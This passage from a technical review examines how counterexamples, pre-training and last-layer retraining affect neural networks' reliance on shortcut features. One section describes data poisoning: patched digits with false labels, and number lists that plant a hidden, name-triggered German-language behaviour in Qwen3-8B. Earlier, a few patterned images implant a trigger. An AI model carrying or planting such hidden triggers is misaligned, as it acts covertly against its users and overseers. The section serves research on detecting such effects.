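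Two other studies allow a rough comparison. Sagawa and colleagues applied standard training to models of many sizes on CelebA and Waterbirds. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues trained models on MNLI, a collection of 393,000 sentence pairs, to judge whether one sentence follows from another (*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, 2020). When the first sentence contains every word of the second, the second usually follows from it, so word overlap is a shortcut. Only 727 pairs have complete overlap but a second sentence that doesn't follow from the first. An example of such a pair would be "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and "The manager saw the tourists".

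HANS, the test set for this shortcut, contains only pairs with high overlap. The second sentence follows from the first in half of these pairs, so a model that relies entirely on overlap scores 50%. A score of 62.5% therefore means the model got at least 25% of the counterexamples right.

| Task and shortcut | Model | Counterexamples | *q* | Accuracy on new counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
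| Digit, colour | Network with three hidden layers | 300 | 0.5% | 28.2% |
| | | 600 | 1% | 44.8% |
| | | 1,200 | 2% | 58.1% |
| | | 3,000 | 5% | 75.2% |
| Object, corruption (version 1) | ResNet-20 | 250 | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| | | 500 | 1% | 14.2% |
| | | 1,000 | 2% | 22.7% |
| | | 2,500 | 5% | 39.4% |
| Object, corruption (version 2) | ResNet-20 | 250 | 0.5% | 10.0% |
| | | 500 | 1% | 12.1% |
| | | 1,000 | 2% | 20.5% |
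| | | 2,500 | 5% | 35.0% |
| Blond hair, gender (CelebA) | ResNet-10 of any width | 1,387 | 0.9% | below 50% (worst group) |
| Bird, background (Waterbirds) | Linear classifier on ResNet-18 features | 240 | 5% | about 56% (worst group) |
| Entailment, word overlap (MNLI) | BERT-base | 727 | 0.2% | at least 25% |
| | RoBERTa-large | 727 | 0.2% | at least 54% |

In the experiments of Nam and colleagues, accuracy rose steadily with the share of counterexamples, *q*, with no sign of a threshold. Networks trained without the correlation reached 96% accuracy on digits and 80% on objects. At *q* = 5%, the digit classifier was still about 21 points below its baseline, and the object classifiers were at least 40 points below theirs. At *q* = 0.5%, the object classifiers scored about 10%, the accuracy expected from guessing among ten classes. A network that always followed the corruption would have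 scored 0%.

The table also shows that *q* alone does not predict accuracy well. At 5%, accuracy ranges from 35% to 75%, and the language models did better at 0.2% than the object classifiers did at 1%. The tasks differ in too many ways for these rows to show why. Nam and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in another experiment, using the same kind of pictures but swapping the roles of colour and digit. When colour was the label and the digit was the shortcut, accuracy on a test set without the correlation was 99.97%, compared with 100% for a network trained without it. When the digit was the label, accuracy was 50.3%, compared with 96.4%. The swap did not change the number or share of mismatched pictures. Colour is easier to extract than the shape of a digit, so a network trained to predict colour does not need to use the shape.

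The digit experiment can't show whether the number, share or variety of counterexamples produced the improvement. There are 90 ways to combine a digit with a wrong colour. At *q* = 0.5%, the training set has about three examples of each combination, and at 5% it has about 33.

### Why extra weight failed in large models

A small share of counterexamples might not matter if each one had more influence. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by giving all four groups the same total weight in the loss, so one blond man in CelebA counted about as much as 52 dark-haired women. This weighting does not change the number, share or variety of the counterexamples.

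They tried the extra weight on models of different sizes. For CelebA, they varied the width of a ResNet-10 from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed each picture through a fixed ResNet-18, converted its output into 1 to 10,000 random features, and trained only the weights on those features.

| | Worst-group error of the best small model | Worst-group error of large models |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
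| Waterbirds | 26.6% | at least 42.4% |

The small models could not fit all the training pictures, and their worst-group training errors were 12.4% and 17.7%. The large models fitted every training picture and had lower average test error, but they lost most of the benefit of the extra weight.

Under standard training, small and large models both relied on shortcuts, with worst-group error above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds at every size. Model size determined whether extra weight on the counterexamples could help. A small model can't fit the whole training set, so the weights influence which errors it makes. A large model can fit every example, and the max-margin classifier it approaches is the same with or without the weights.

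Experiments with a strong penalty on the size of a model's parameters support this explanation. The penalty stopped large models from fitting every training example, and the extra weight then reduced worst-group error considerably, though average accuracy fell somewhat. The same penalty did not help with standard training.

### Why discarding majority examples worked

Sagawa and colleagues then discarded pictures at random until every group was as small as the smallest one. This left 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds. On the reduced CelebA, a large network had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained on all the data with extra weight. Their average errors were similar, at 11.1% and 11.3%. On both datasets, larger models now had lower worst-group and average error.

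This improvement can't come from having more counterexamples. The reduced CelebA contains the same 1,387 blond men, but their share has risen from 0.9% to 25%. Reducing each Waterbirds group to 56 examples leaves only 112 of the original 240 counterexamples, but raises *q* from 5% to 50%. The share therefore matters more here than the count. Nagarajan and colleagues likewise increased reliance on a shortcut just by repeating majority examples.

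Sagawa and colleagues explain the result by how many examples a large model has to memorise, which can be estimated from their simulation. It has 3,000 examples, each with 100 core numbers and 100 shortcut numbers. The core numbers equal the label, +1 or −1, plus noise with a variance of 100. The shortcut numbers have noise with a variance of only 1, but in 10% of the examples they are centred on the wrong label. Averaging an example's core numbers removes most of their noise, but the average still has the wrong sign in about 16% of examples. The average of the shortcut numbers has the wrong sign in about 10% of examples, almost always because of the deliberate mismatch.

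| | Examples to memorise when using the core feature | Examples to memorise when using the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 examples | about 480 | 300 |
| 600 examples in equal groups | about 95 | 300 |

With all the data, a classifier has to memorise fewer examples if it uses the shortcut than if it uses the core feature. Discarding 2,400 majority examples reverses this. The core feature was misleading on many of those examples, so a classifier that uses it now has far fewer to memorise, while the number of counterexamples that a classifier using the shortcut has to memorise stays the same. Giving counterexamples extra weight doesn't change how many examples the classifier has to memorise in either case.

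The simulation reproduced the pattern in the image datasets. With extra weight for the smaller groups, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, and the error of large models levelled off at about 55%. When the researchers replaced the shortcut's signal with noise, a large model did best. They also varied *q* and the noise separately:

- As *q* fell, worst-group error rose at all sizes, and large models did increasingly worse than small ones. At *q* = 50%, large models did better than every small one.
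- Reducing the noise in the shortcut made large models worse but barely affected small ones. Small models did better than large ones only when the shortcut was at least as clean as the core feature.

The total stayed at 3,000 examples, so the number of counterexamples changed along with *q*. The accompanying theorem covers only an extreme case. It shows that a sufficiently large linear model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds when the core feature is noisy and there is no more than one counterexample in 2,001 examples.

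The memorisation argument fits Waterbirds less well than it fits the simulation, because the bird is a nearly perfect core feature. Geometric skew is another possible explanation, and it doesn't require a noisy core feature. Discarding most of the majority examples also discards most of the hard ones, so fitting the remaining data without the shortcut takes smaller weights, closer to what the counterexamples alone require. If this explanation is right, the effect depends on whether the majority examples are harder to fit than the counterexamples, rather than on the counterexamples' share of the data. Discarding majority examples at random changes both the share and the relative difficulty.

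Later studies show that larger models don't necessarily depend more on shortcuts. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, found that networks with more parameters do not always learn shortcuts more easily. Tu and colleagues found that larger language models did better on HANS. BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, scored 62.5%, and BERT-large, with 340 million parameters and the same pre-training text, scored 71.4%. Neither study gave counterexamples extra weight, so their results don't contradict what Sagawa and colleagues observed.

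### How few examples create a shortcut

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri asked how many examples it takes to teach a network a shortcut. They added a fixed pattern, such as a small square in the corner or a faint layer of random pixels, to a few training pictures of one class. No picture of any other class had the pattern, so the shortcut had no counterexamples. The datasets were handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, each with at least 50,000 training pictures.

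The effect was measured by adding the pattern to test pictures and counting how often this raised the predicted probability of the target class by more than 0.1. This count measures misleading evidence almost directly, so it also detects shortcuts too weak to change the predicted class.

For the strongest random pattern, the measure rose markedly between zero and three patterned examples, on all three datasets and for both target classes tested. In some cases one example was enough to raise it. Patterns spread over the whole picture generally had more effect than small local ones. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures hardly changed, so a normal evaluation would have missed the shortcut. Accuracy on patterned test pictures began to fall noticeably at around 10 to 100 patterned training examples, although the strongest pattern caused some errors even in networks trained without it.

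Natural backgrounds can have a similar effect. The team used NICO++, a collection of photographs labelled by object and by setting, such as autumn, grass or water. They removed one setting from the training data, put back a few photographs of a single class in that setting, and counted how often the network assigned that class to other objects photographed there. Ten photographs, less than 0.02% of the training data, had a significant effect in five of nine trials. The other four trials show that a rare natural background doesn't always become a shortcut, or at least not one strong enough to change a network's answers.

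The shortcut that three examples created here is very different from the one that 3,000 counterexamples failed to remove in the experiments by Nam and colleagues, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Nothing in the training data contradicted the rare pattern, and it only had to shift some probabilities by 0.1, whereas the colour of the digits predicted the label in at least 95% of the training pictures. The rare-pattern experiments do suggest that the number of examples supporting a shortcut matters little when no examples contradict it. Similarly, in a simplified linear model by Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, a pattern's influence rises sharply as soon as the share of examples containing it exceeds zero, if the pattern is strong compared with the noise around it.

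Penalising large weights and adding random noise to the pictures reduced the effect without much loss of accuracy, but none of the tested methods removed it completely.

### Counterexamples of two kinds

Sentences and other sequences make it easier to vary the kind of counterexample. In *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) trained a small network on sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was whether the sequence contained a 2. The core feature was one of four rules, ranging from the easiest, that the sequence contains a 1, to the hardest, that two neighbouring numbers are equal. The label was 1 when the rule held and 0 when it didn't.

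The initial 200,000 examples contained either both features or neither, so the shortcut always gave the correct label. The researchers then added between 0 and 100,000 counterexamples of each of two kinds. *Shortcut-only* counterexamples contain a 2 but don't satisfy the rule, while *core-only* counterexamples satisfy the rule but contain no 2. In the overlap task, a shortcut-only counterexample is a pair of sentences that share their words but not their meaning. These pairs are easy to write. It is much harder to produce large numbers of core-only counterexamples, in which the second sentence follows from the first without reusing its words.

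Each kind of counterexample mainly corrected errors on test examples of the same kind. In a statistical analysis of 1,191 trained models, adding shortcut-only counterexamples raised accuracy on shortcut-only test examples but had no significant effect on core-only ones. Adding core-only counterexamples raised accuracy on core-only test examples and slightly lowered it on shortcut-only ones.

The small decline comes from how the network treats sequences without a 2. Before any counterexamples are added, it predicts label 1 for sequences with a 2 and label 0 for the rest. As core-only counterexamples are added, up to about 2,000 (1% of the data), it gets more core-only test examples right but makes more mistakes on sequences with neither feature. Jha and colleagues infer that the network has not started to use the core feature and has only shifted its predictions for sequences without a 2 from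 label 0 towards label 1. Accuracy on all four combinations of the features began to rise together only when they added more counterexamples. Testing only on core-only examples would have shown steady improvement from the start.

The number of counterexamples the network needed depended heavily on the core feature. When the rule was "contains a 1", the network learned to ignore the shortcut with only 10 shortcut-only counterexamples for 100,000 examples containing both features. When the rule was "two neighbouring numbers are equal", 100,000 shortcut-only counterexamples stopped it from relying on the shortcut, but it used the core feature reliably only in some runs that also had a very large number of core-only counterexamples.

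Jha and colleagues added counterexamples to a fixed initial dataset, so the number of counterexamples and their share of the data rose together, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Their comparison of two kinds of counterexamples is still good evidence about variety, because equal numbers of each kind had different effects.

### How pre-training changes the number needed

If the number of counterexamples a network needs depends on how hard the core feature is to extract, pre-training should lower that number by making some core features easier to extract. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, using language models pre-trained on large amounts of text. They fine-tuned the models to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of core feature and shortcut. In one pair, the core feature was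 whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" is a counterexample because the noun just before the verb is singular but the sentence is ungrammatical.

One study measured how easily a model can extract a feature by training it to detect that feature alone and recording how many bits it takes to transmit the correct answers with the model's help. The sooner the model learns to predict the answers well, the fewer bits are needed. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on about 2,000 sentences, with shortcut-only counterexamples making up 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the data, and recorded the lowest share at which its score on the task exceeded 0.99 out of 1.

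This share was lower when the core feature was easier to extract relative to the shortcut. The rank correlation, where −1 is a perfect inverse ranking, was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the core feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, some models needed no counterexamples. This matches the pattern Nam and colleagues found with colours and digits, but includes many intermediate cases. Lovering and colleagues note that they have shown a correlation, not that making a feature easier to extract would cause a model to use it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) later extended the question to fine-tuning with rewards instead of labelled answers, and found that this also favours features that are easier to extract.

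The experiments on MNLI by Tu and colleagues show more directly that pre-training helps models learn from a few counterexamples but doesn't remove the need for them. BERT-base scored 62.5% on HANS after pre-training but only 49.9% when they trained it from scratch on the same sentence pairs. To test whether the pre-trained models still depended on counterexamples, they removed training pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, starting with those that had the most word overlap. By the time they had removed 6.4%, most of the pre-trained models scored about as poorly as a model trained from scratch. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause a comparable drop.

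A few hundred counterexamples are not always enough. In a second task, Quora Question Pairs, a model must decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The dataset contains 364,000 pairs. Questions made of exactly the same words usually have the same meaning, and only 247 training pairs have the same words but different meanings. On a test set of such counterexamples and similar pairs, pre-trained BERT-base scored 36.1%, while the version trained from scratch scored 40.6%.

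The question-pair training data contain fewer counterexamples than MNLI, but Tu and colleagues point to the difficulty of the examples. They trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each test set. Accuracy on HANS, whose sentences come from a handful of templates, quickly reached 100%. Accuracy on the question pairs, which are longer and more varied, rose slowly and reached only about 90% with all the examples. The number of counterexamples a model needs therefore grows with the variety of cases it must handle.

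Accuracy on HANS also depended on training time. It kept rising until about the tenth pass through the data, while accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs stopped improving after about three. Stopping training when accuracy on ordinary pairs levels off would therefore leave the model relying on the shortcut more than necessary. The theory of training over time predicts this delay when *q* is small.

*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (Chiang, 2021) suggests how pre-training could shorten this delay. Models such as BERT learn by predicting hidden words from the words around them. If the shortcut is a particular word and the core feature is its context, the model learns to predict the shortcut from the core feature, and this prediction is a new internal feature that depends only on the context. Chiang proved that if the prediction is as good as possible and the context determines the label, the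 feature carries at least as much information about the label as the shortcut does, and there is a way to learn from it just as quickly.

In a small simulation, Chiang counted the training steps that a two-layer network needed to classify every possible example correctly. The core feature was one of up to 500 symbols, and the shortcut agreed with the label in all but a share *q* of examples.

| *q* | Steps without pre-training | Steps with pre-training |
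|---|---|---|
| 50% | 392 | 407 |
| 25% | 772 | 501 |
| 10% | 1,279 | 657 |
| 4% | 1,953 | 857 |

Every step used new examples, so the network never ran out of counterexamples and only their share differed. Without pre-training, reducing *q* from 50% to 4% made training take five times as long, and with pre-training it took about twice as long. The results with pre-training varied considerably between runs, and pre-training helped much less with only 50 symbols. Even after the network without pre-training reached perfect accuracy, its weights were larger on the shortcut than on the core feature, so the shortcut could still contribute misleading evidence.

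### Clean examples that strengthen a hidden association

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where adding correctly labelled examples strengthens a shortcut, although all the results above suggest that it can only weaken the shortcut or leave it unchanged. They took a small network that could already classify handwritten digits and trained it further on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the bottom right corner and the false label 7. The new data also included correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When they put the patch on test pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7s.

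They then repeated the training with 9,000 additional pictures of the digits 0 to 4, correctly labelled and without the patch. The network now classified 60.5% of the patched test pictures as 7s, but almost none of those without the patch. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the share of patched pictures classified as 7s to 6.2%. Since the amount of added data was the same, the difference came from which digits it showed.

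The result is less paradoxical given that the clean pictures are counterexamples to the shape of the digit, not to the patch. In the 500 false examples, both the patch and the shape of a digit from 0 to 4 go with the label 7. The clean pictures show the same shapes with other labels, but none of them has the patch, so the share of counterexamples to the patch remains zero. Only the patch still reliably predicts the false label, and the network relies on it even for digits that never had the patch in training. After training with the counterexamples, the network still makes the error, but only when the patch is present. Jha and colleagues saw something similar when a few counterexamples moved their network from one shortcut rule to another.

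Clarke and colleagues separated count from share more thoroughly in a language model, Qwen3-8B. They told one copy of the model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael, producing 5,000 lists with no German words. A second copy, trained on these lists alone, never answered ordinary questions in German. Another copy was trained on the same 5,000 lists mixed with 100,000 lists that an ordinary copy had produced for other users. It answered in German 72% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

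| What Clarke and colleagues changed | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|
| 5,000 Michael lists, no clean lists | 0% |
| The same lists, trained for as many steps as the largest mixture | 0% |
| Up to 20 times as many Michael lists, no clean lists | at most 4% |
| 5,000 Michael lists and 100,000 clean lists | 72% |
| 30,000 lists in total, 30% of them Michael lists | 58.7% |

Neither the count nor the share of the Michael lists predicts these results. Increasing the count had little effect without clean lists for contrast, and adding clean lists strengthened the association even though it reduced the share from 100% to about 5%. With 100,000 clean lists, the model still needed about 500 Michael lists to learn the association. The clean data also had to resemble the rest of the training data. The German answers disappeared when the researchers replaced the clean lists with general instructions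 and answers, and also when they removed the names from all the prompts.

A simple regression model shows how contrast could have this effect. It has one feature for the task (continuing a list of numbers) and one for the name, and it penalises large weights. In the Michael lists the two features always occur together, so the data can't show which of them goes with German. The task is assumed to be the larger feature, so it can explain the behaviour with a smaller weight, and the penalty favours it. Ordinary questions mention Michael but don't involve the task, so the model answers them in English. With *P* Michael lists and *C* clean lists, the fraction of the behaviour that the name alone produces is

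1/(1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *ρC*)).

Here *a* is the strength of the penalty on the task, *c* is the strength of the penalty on the name, and *ρ* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the Michael lists, from 0 to 1. Clarke and colleagues chose *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 for illustration. With these values, 5,000 Michael lists alone give 3%. Adding 1,000 closely matched clean lists raises this to 37%, and adding 100,000 raises it to 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated (*ρ* = 0), the figure stays at 3% however many are added.

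The formula fits the overall pattern of the results but not every result. It predicts that Michael lists alone can never produce much of the effect, yet 50,000 or more were enough to do so in another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it. It also leaves out the training method, although the German answers disappeared when the researchers trained Gemma with plain gradient descent on small batches instead of a variant of Adam.

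## Measurements inside trained networks

Most of the experiments so far changed the training data or the test inputs and recorded the network's answers. A correct label for a cow on sand doesn't show whether the network ignores the sand or uses it but gives more weight to the cow. Researchers have four ways of looking inside the network to find out.

Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict an image's background from the network's internal activations. This shows whether the network represents the background, but not whether it uses the background to classify the image.

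Researchers can also read the weights in the last layer. A feature with zero weight there can't affect a logit through that layer, so the weights give more direct evidence than probes of which features the network uses. But the contributions of several neurons can cancel out, and researchers still need to know which neurons respond to a feature such as sand.

Researchers can freeze all but the last layer of a network and retrain that layer on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. If accuracy on new counterexamples rises, the frozen features already contained enough information to classify them more accurately than the old last layer did.

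Finally, researchers can switch off chosen neurons and see which answers change. This shows that those answers depended on the neurons, but it doesn't show what information the neurons carried.

### Shortcuts that stay represented

A shortcut is easiest to trace through a network when the experimenter knows exactly which inputs determine it. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) built tasks where this is known. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s, in which one block determines the core feature, another determines the shortcut, and the rest is noise.

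In the *parity* task, a feature is the product of the numbers in its block. Knowing some of the numbers is no help unless all the others are known too, and the time needed to learn a parity grows exponentially with the length of the block. In the *staircase* task, a feature is +1 if

*x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + …

is at least zero, and −1 otherwise. Here a network can learn the short products first and build on them, so the time grows much more slowly. The length of a block therefore sets how hard its feature is. In the main experiments, the shortcut had 4 numbers and the core feature 10 in the parity task, and 7 and 14 in the staircase task.

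Qiu and colleagues trained networks with 100 hidden units on a constant supply of new examples. At intervals, they recorded each network's own predictions and fitted new last layers to predict each feature separately. The networks eventually learned the core feature, even when *q* was 1%. At *q* = 10%, the new last layers could still decode the shortcut from the hidden units long afterwards, even with a penalty on large weights. At *q* = 40%, the shortcut became harder to decode as the network learned the core feature.

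The four-point model, which uses the same loss as Qiu and colleagues' analysis, explains part of this pattern. As the core feature grows, the value at which the shortcut's contribution to the margin settles falls by half, from 2.20 to 1.10 at *q* = 10% and from 0.41 to 0.20 at *q* = 40%. The shortcut therefore ends up much weaker when counterexamples are common. But the model does not explain why a network would lose the information in one case and keep it in the other.

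The hidden units divided into two groups, as in the XOR simulations. Some units acquired large weights on the shortcut's numbers early in training and kept them. Other units, whose weights on the shortcut had not risen early, later developed large weights on the core numbers. In a four-layer network, the core units in one layer relied mainly on core units in the layer below. Qiu and colleagues proved, under strong simplifying assumptions, that a shortcut unit receives no gradient on the core numbers late in training. The network then learns the core feature in other units instead of converting the shortcut units.

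On photographs, how well a network represents a shortcut is a poor guide to how much the network relies on it. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested how well a retrained last layer could predict the shortcut before and after networks were trained on CelebA or Waterbirds. Training on CelebA made gender harder to decode in many networks, even though standard training on that dataset makes networks rely heavily on gender. On Waterbirds, the background became easier to decode in some networks and harder in others.

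### Shortcuts that keep their weight

In the Boolean tasks, Qiu and colleagues also compared the last layer's average weight on core units with its average weight on shortcut units. They did this after standard training and again after retraining the last layer, either on the original mixture or on data where the shortcut was uncorrelated with the label.

| Last layer | Parity: core units | Parity: shortcut units | Staircase: core units | Staircase: shortcut units |
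|---|---|---|---|---|
| After standard training | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| Retrained on the original mixture | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Retrained on uncorrelated data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

After standard training, the average weight on shortcut units was more than half of that on core units. Retraining made all the weights smaller, so the useful comparison is within each row. With uncorrelated data, the weight on shortcut units almost disappeared. The shortcut units depend mainly on the shortcut's numbers, so their weight after standard training is good evidence that the shortcut was still adding to the logits after the network had learned the core feature. Changing the shortcut in the input and measuring the logits is a more direct test.

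Qiu and colleagues checked only some of these results on images. They tracked how well each feature could be decoded during training and tested whether core and shortcut features used different neurons. They did not repeat the table's comparison of last-layer weights.

To test whether the core and shortcut features use separate neurons, they used ResNet-50s trained on Waterbirds, on CelebA and on stacked pictures like those of Kirichenko and colleagues. They retrained each network's last layer once to predict the core feature and once to predict the shortcut, then counted the neurons whose weights exceeded a threshold each time. The last column below gives the overlap expected if both sets of neurons were drawn at random from the 2,048 features of a standard ResNet-50.

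| Dataset | Neurons used for core feature | Neurons used for shortcut | Used for both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 4.7 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 9.7 |
| Stacked pictures | 86 | 81 | 5 | 3.4 |

The small overlap is weak evidence for the two separate subnetworks that Qiu and colleagues infer from it, because it is slightly larger than chance would produce, and any two small selections from 2,048 neurons will usually have few members in common. Removing the shared neurons did little damage. On Waterbirds, for example, the score for predicting the bird fell from 0.834 to 0.779, equivalent to a drop in accuracy from about 92% to 89%. This shows that the two features can be decoded from separate sets of neurons, but not that the network itself keeps them apart. The logits that Kirichenko and colleagues measured for birds and backgrounds are better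 evidence of separate processing, because they added up almost as if the network had scored each part on its own.

### Whether reweighting changes the answer

Kirichenko and colleagues turned last-layer retraining into a method called *deep feature reweighting*. After training a network in the standard way, they discard its last layer, pass a small set of held-out pictures through the remaining layers, and save the resulting features. This set contains equally many pictures from each of the four groups, so the background or gender no longer predicts the label. They then fit a logistic regression to these features, with a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero. They do this ten times on different balanced subsets and average the weights to get the new last layer.

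Several other comparisons help to explain the result. Except in the last two rows, the networks started from ImageNet training or, in the third row, from balanced data alone.

| Training | Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | CelebA, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Same network, last layer retrained on held-out pictures | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| All layers retrained from scratch on held-out pictures | 35.6% | 77.8% |
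| Same network as in the first row, last layer retrained on training pictures | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| Standard training without the smallest groups | 31.9% | 21.7% |
| Same network, last layer retrained on training pictures from all groups | 89.9% | 89.0% |
| ImageNet network with no other training, last layer retrained | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Standard training from random weights | 6.9% | 39.8% |
| Same network, last layer retrained on held-out pictures | 53.9% | 85.0% |

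Retraining only the last layer on balanced pictures raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA. The other layers were frozen, so their features must already have contained most of what the better classifier needed. The balanced pictures alone do not explain the gain, because training every layer on them from scratch worked much less well. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the network had learned the core feature during standard training, but that its last layer gave the shortcut too much weight.

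Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA, as expected if the old last layer had been using the shortcut to get majority examples right. The frozen features still represent the background or gender exactly as well as before, but the shortcut decides the answer less often. Accuracy can't show whether the shortcut still contributes a smaller amount to the logits.

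The same imbalance appeared when Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the Waterbirds task, making the background the label and the bird the shortcut. The network's worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary test pictures but 93.1% when the bird was missing, so it had learned to recognise the backgrounds, but the birds were causing errors. Reliance on the wrong feature in Waterbirds therefore doesn't depend on backgrounds being easier to recognise than birds.

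Izmailov and colleagues tested whether training methods designed for robustness produce better features or only better last layers. One such method, group DRO, concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss. On Waterbirds, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.6% when they stopped training at the best point, compared with 68.8% for standard training. After they retrained the last layers, group DRO reached 90% and standard training 91.1%. On all six image and text datasets, no robust method beat standard training by more than one or two points once both had new last layers. Most of group DRO's advantage therefore came from how its last layer weighted the features.

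Other training choices affected the last layer and the features differently. Without a penalty on large weights, networks trained on CelebA had the lowest worst-group accuracy of any setting, but they did best after last-layer retraining. In most group DRO runs, worst-group accuracy fell late in training, and retraining the last layer recovered much of the loss. A network can thus become more dependent on a shortcut while its representation of the core feature remains good.

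### When last-layer retraining misleads

Success with a new last layer shows that a network's features are useful, but not when the network learned them. Most networks in these experiments had first trained on ImageNet, which includes many pictures of birds. Kirichenko and colleagues got 88.7% on Waterbirds from an ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds, about four points less than from the network that had. Izmailov and colleagues found an even smaller difference with ConvNext Large, a later image network trained on a larger version of ImageNet, whose worst-group accuracy was 94% without training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. These results suggest that standard training on Waterbirds failed to use a core feature the network already had.

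Networks trained from random weights avoid this problem. On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy only to 53.9%, so 4,795 pictures were apparently too few for the network to learn good bird features. On CelebA, which has about 34 times as many pictures, retraining raised it from 39.8% to 85.0%. The CelebA result is much stronger evidence that a network can learn the core feature from data with a shortcut and still rely too little on that feature.

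Even then, the new last layer may combine features that the network learned for some other purpose. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network on coloured digits, where an uncorrelated training set gave a worst-group accuracy of 94.5%. With *q* = 0.5%, the trained network scored 0%, and retraining the last layer raised this to 80.4%. With no counterexamples, retraining still gave 77.3%, so most of the accuracy recovered at *q* = 0.5% is weak evidence of what the network learned from the counterexamples. At *q* = 5%, the score after retraining was 91.6%, which suggests that more counterexamples did improve the features.

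The inference also fails when the shortcut has kept the network from learning the core feature well. When Kirichenko and colleagues stacked pictures of a car or truck (the core feature) with a handwritten 0 or 1 (the shortcut) and included no counterexamples, they could not reliably recover the core feature. Qiu and colleagues made a harder version, with a cat or dog as the core feature, a car or truck as the shortcut, and *q* = 5%. On balanced test data, accuracy was about 69% after standard training and 78% after they retrained the last layer on uncorrelated data. A network trained from the start without the correlation reached 85%. Retraining the last layer therefore recovered about half of the lost accuracy, and the rest was presumably lost because the network had learned poorer features.

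The result is similar for texture. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on the stylised pictures of Geirhos and colleagues, and the network's shape share rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those pictures raises it to 81.4%. If the original features had represented shape well enough for retraining the last layer to suffice, the two figures should have been closer.

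The balanced pictures remove the correlation with the shortcut, but they also make both labels equally common. Only 15% of the CelebA training pictures show blond people, which may be part of why a network misses blond men. Retraining on equal numbers of each label makes the network more likely to answer "blond" for everyone. Qiu and colleagues point to earlier studies in which balancing only the labels worked about as well as more elaborate methods on real datasets. Some of the 41-point gain on CelebA may therefore come from the change in label frequency.

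For text, it is unclear whether the two features can be separated. In one version of the MNLI task, the shortcut is words such as "no" and "never", which are common when two sentences contradict each other. But deleting "never" changes what a sentence means, so the word is also part of the core feature. Last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy on this task from 65.9% to 74.7%, a smaller gain than on either image dataset.

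### Memorised counterexamples

In the four-point model, memorising the counterexamples lets the shortcut grow. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons responsible for memorisation in a real network, a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. They treated each channel, a filter applied across the whole picture, as one neuron. They switched off the channels with the largest weights, or those to which a group's loss was most sensitive.

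Switching off one to three channels changed training accuracy by up to 11.96 percentage points on the counterexample groups and by at most 2.15 points on the majority groups. Replacing the channels' weights with small random numbers also produced this effect. The table shows the results of switching off the three channels with the largest weights.

| Group | Training accuracy before | Change in training accuracy | Change in test accuracy |
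|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 97.3% | 0.9 points | 1.8 points |
| Landbird on water | 47.8% | 1.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Waterbird on land | 69.6% | 10.7 points | 0.3 points |
| Waterbird on water | 97.6% | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |

You et al. conclude that a few neurons memorise the counterexamples. The results for waterbirds on land fit this account, because accuracy changed on training pictures but hardly at all on new ones. However, the training set contains only 56 of these pictures, so the 10.7-point change is about six pictures. For landbirds on water, accuracy changed slightly more on test pictures than on training pictures, which is the opposite of what memorisation would produce. That group fit the account better when the researchers switched off only one channel, which changed accuracy by 4.9 points on training pictures and 0.9 on test pictures.

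The first column is a more serious problem. This network misclassified more than half of the landbirds on water in its training set, whereas the networks of Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues got every group right in training. It can't have memorised pictures that it still gets wrong. Counterexamples on which the classifier is unsure also have margins close to zero, so almost any disturbance will change more answers among them than among majority examples. Comparing these results with equally disruptive changes to other channels would help distinguish this effect from memorisation.

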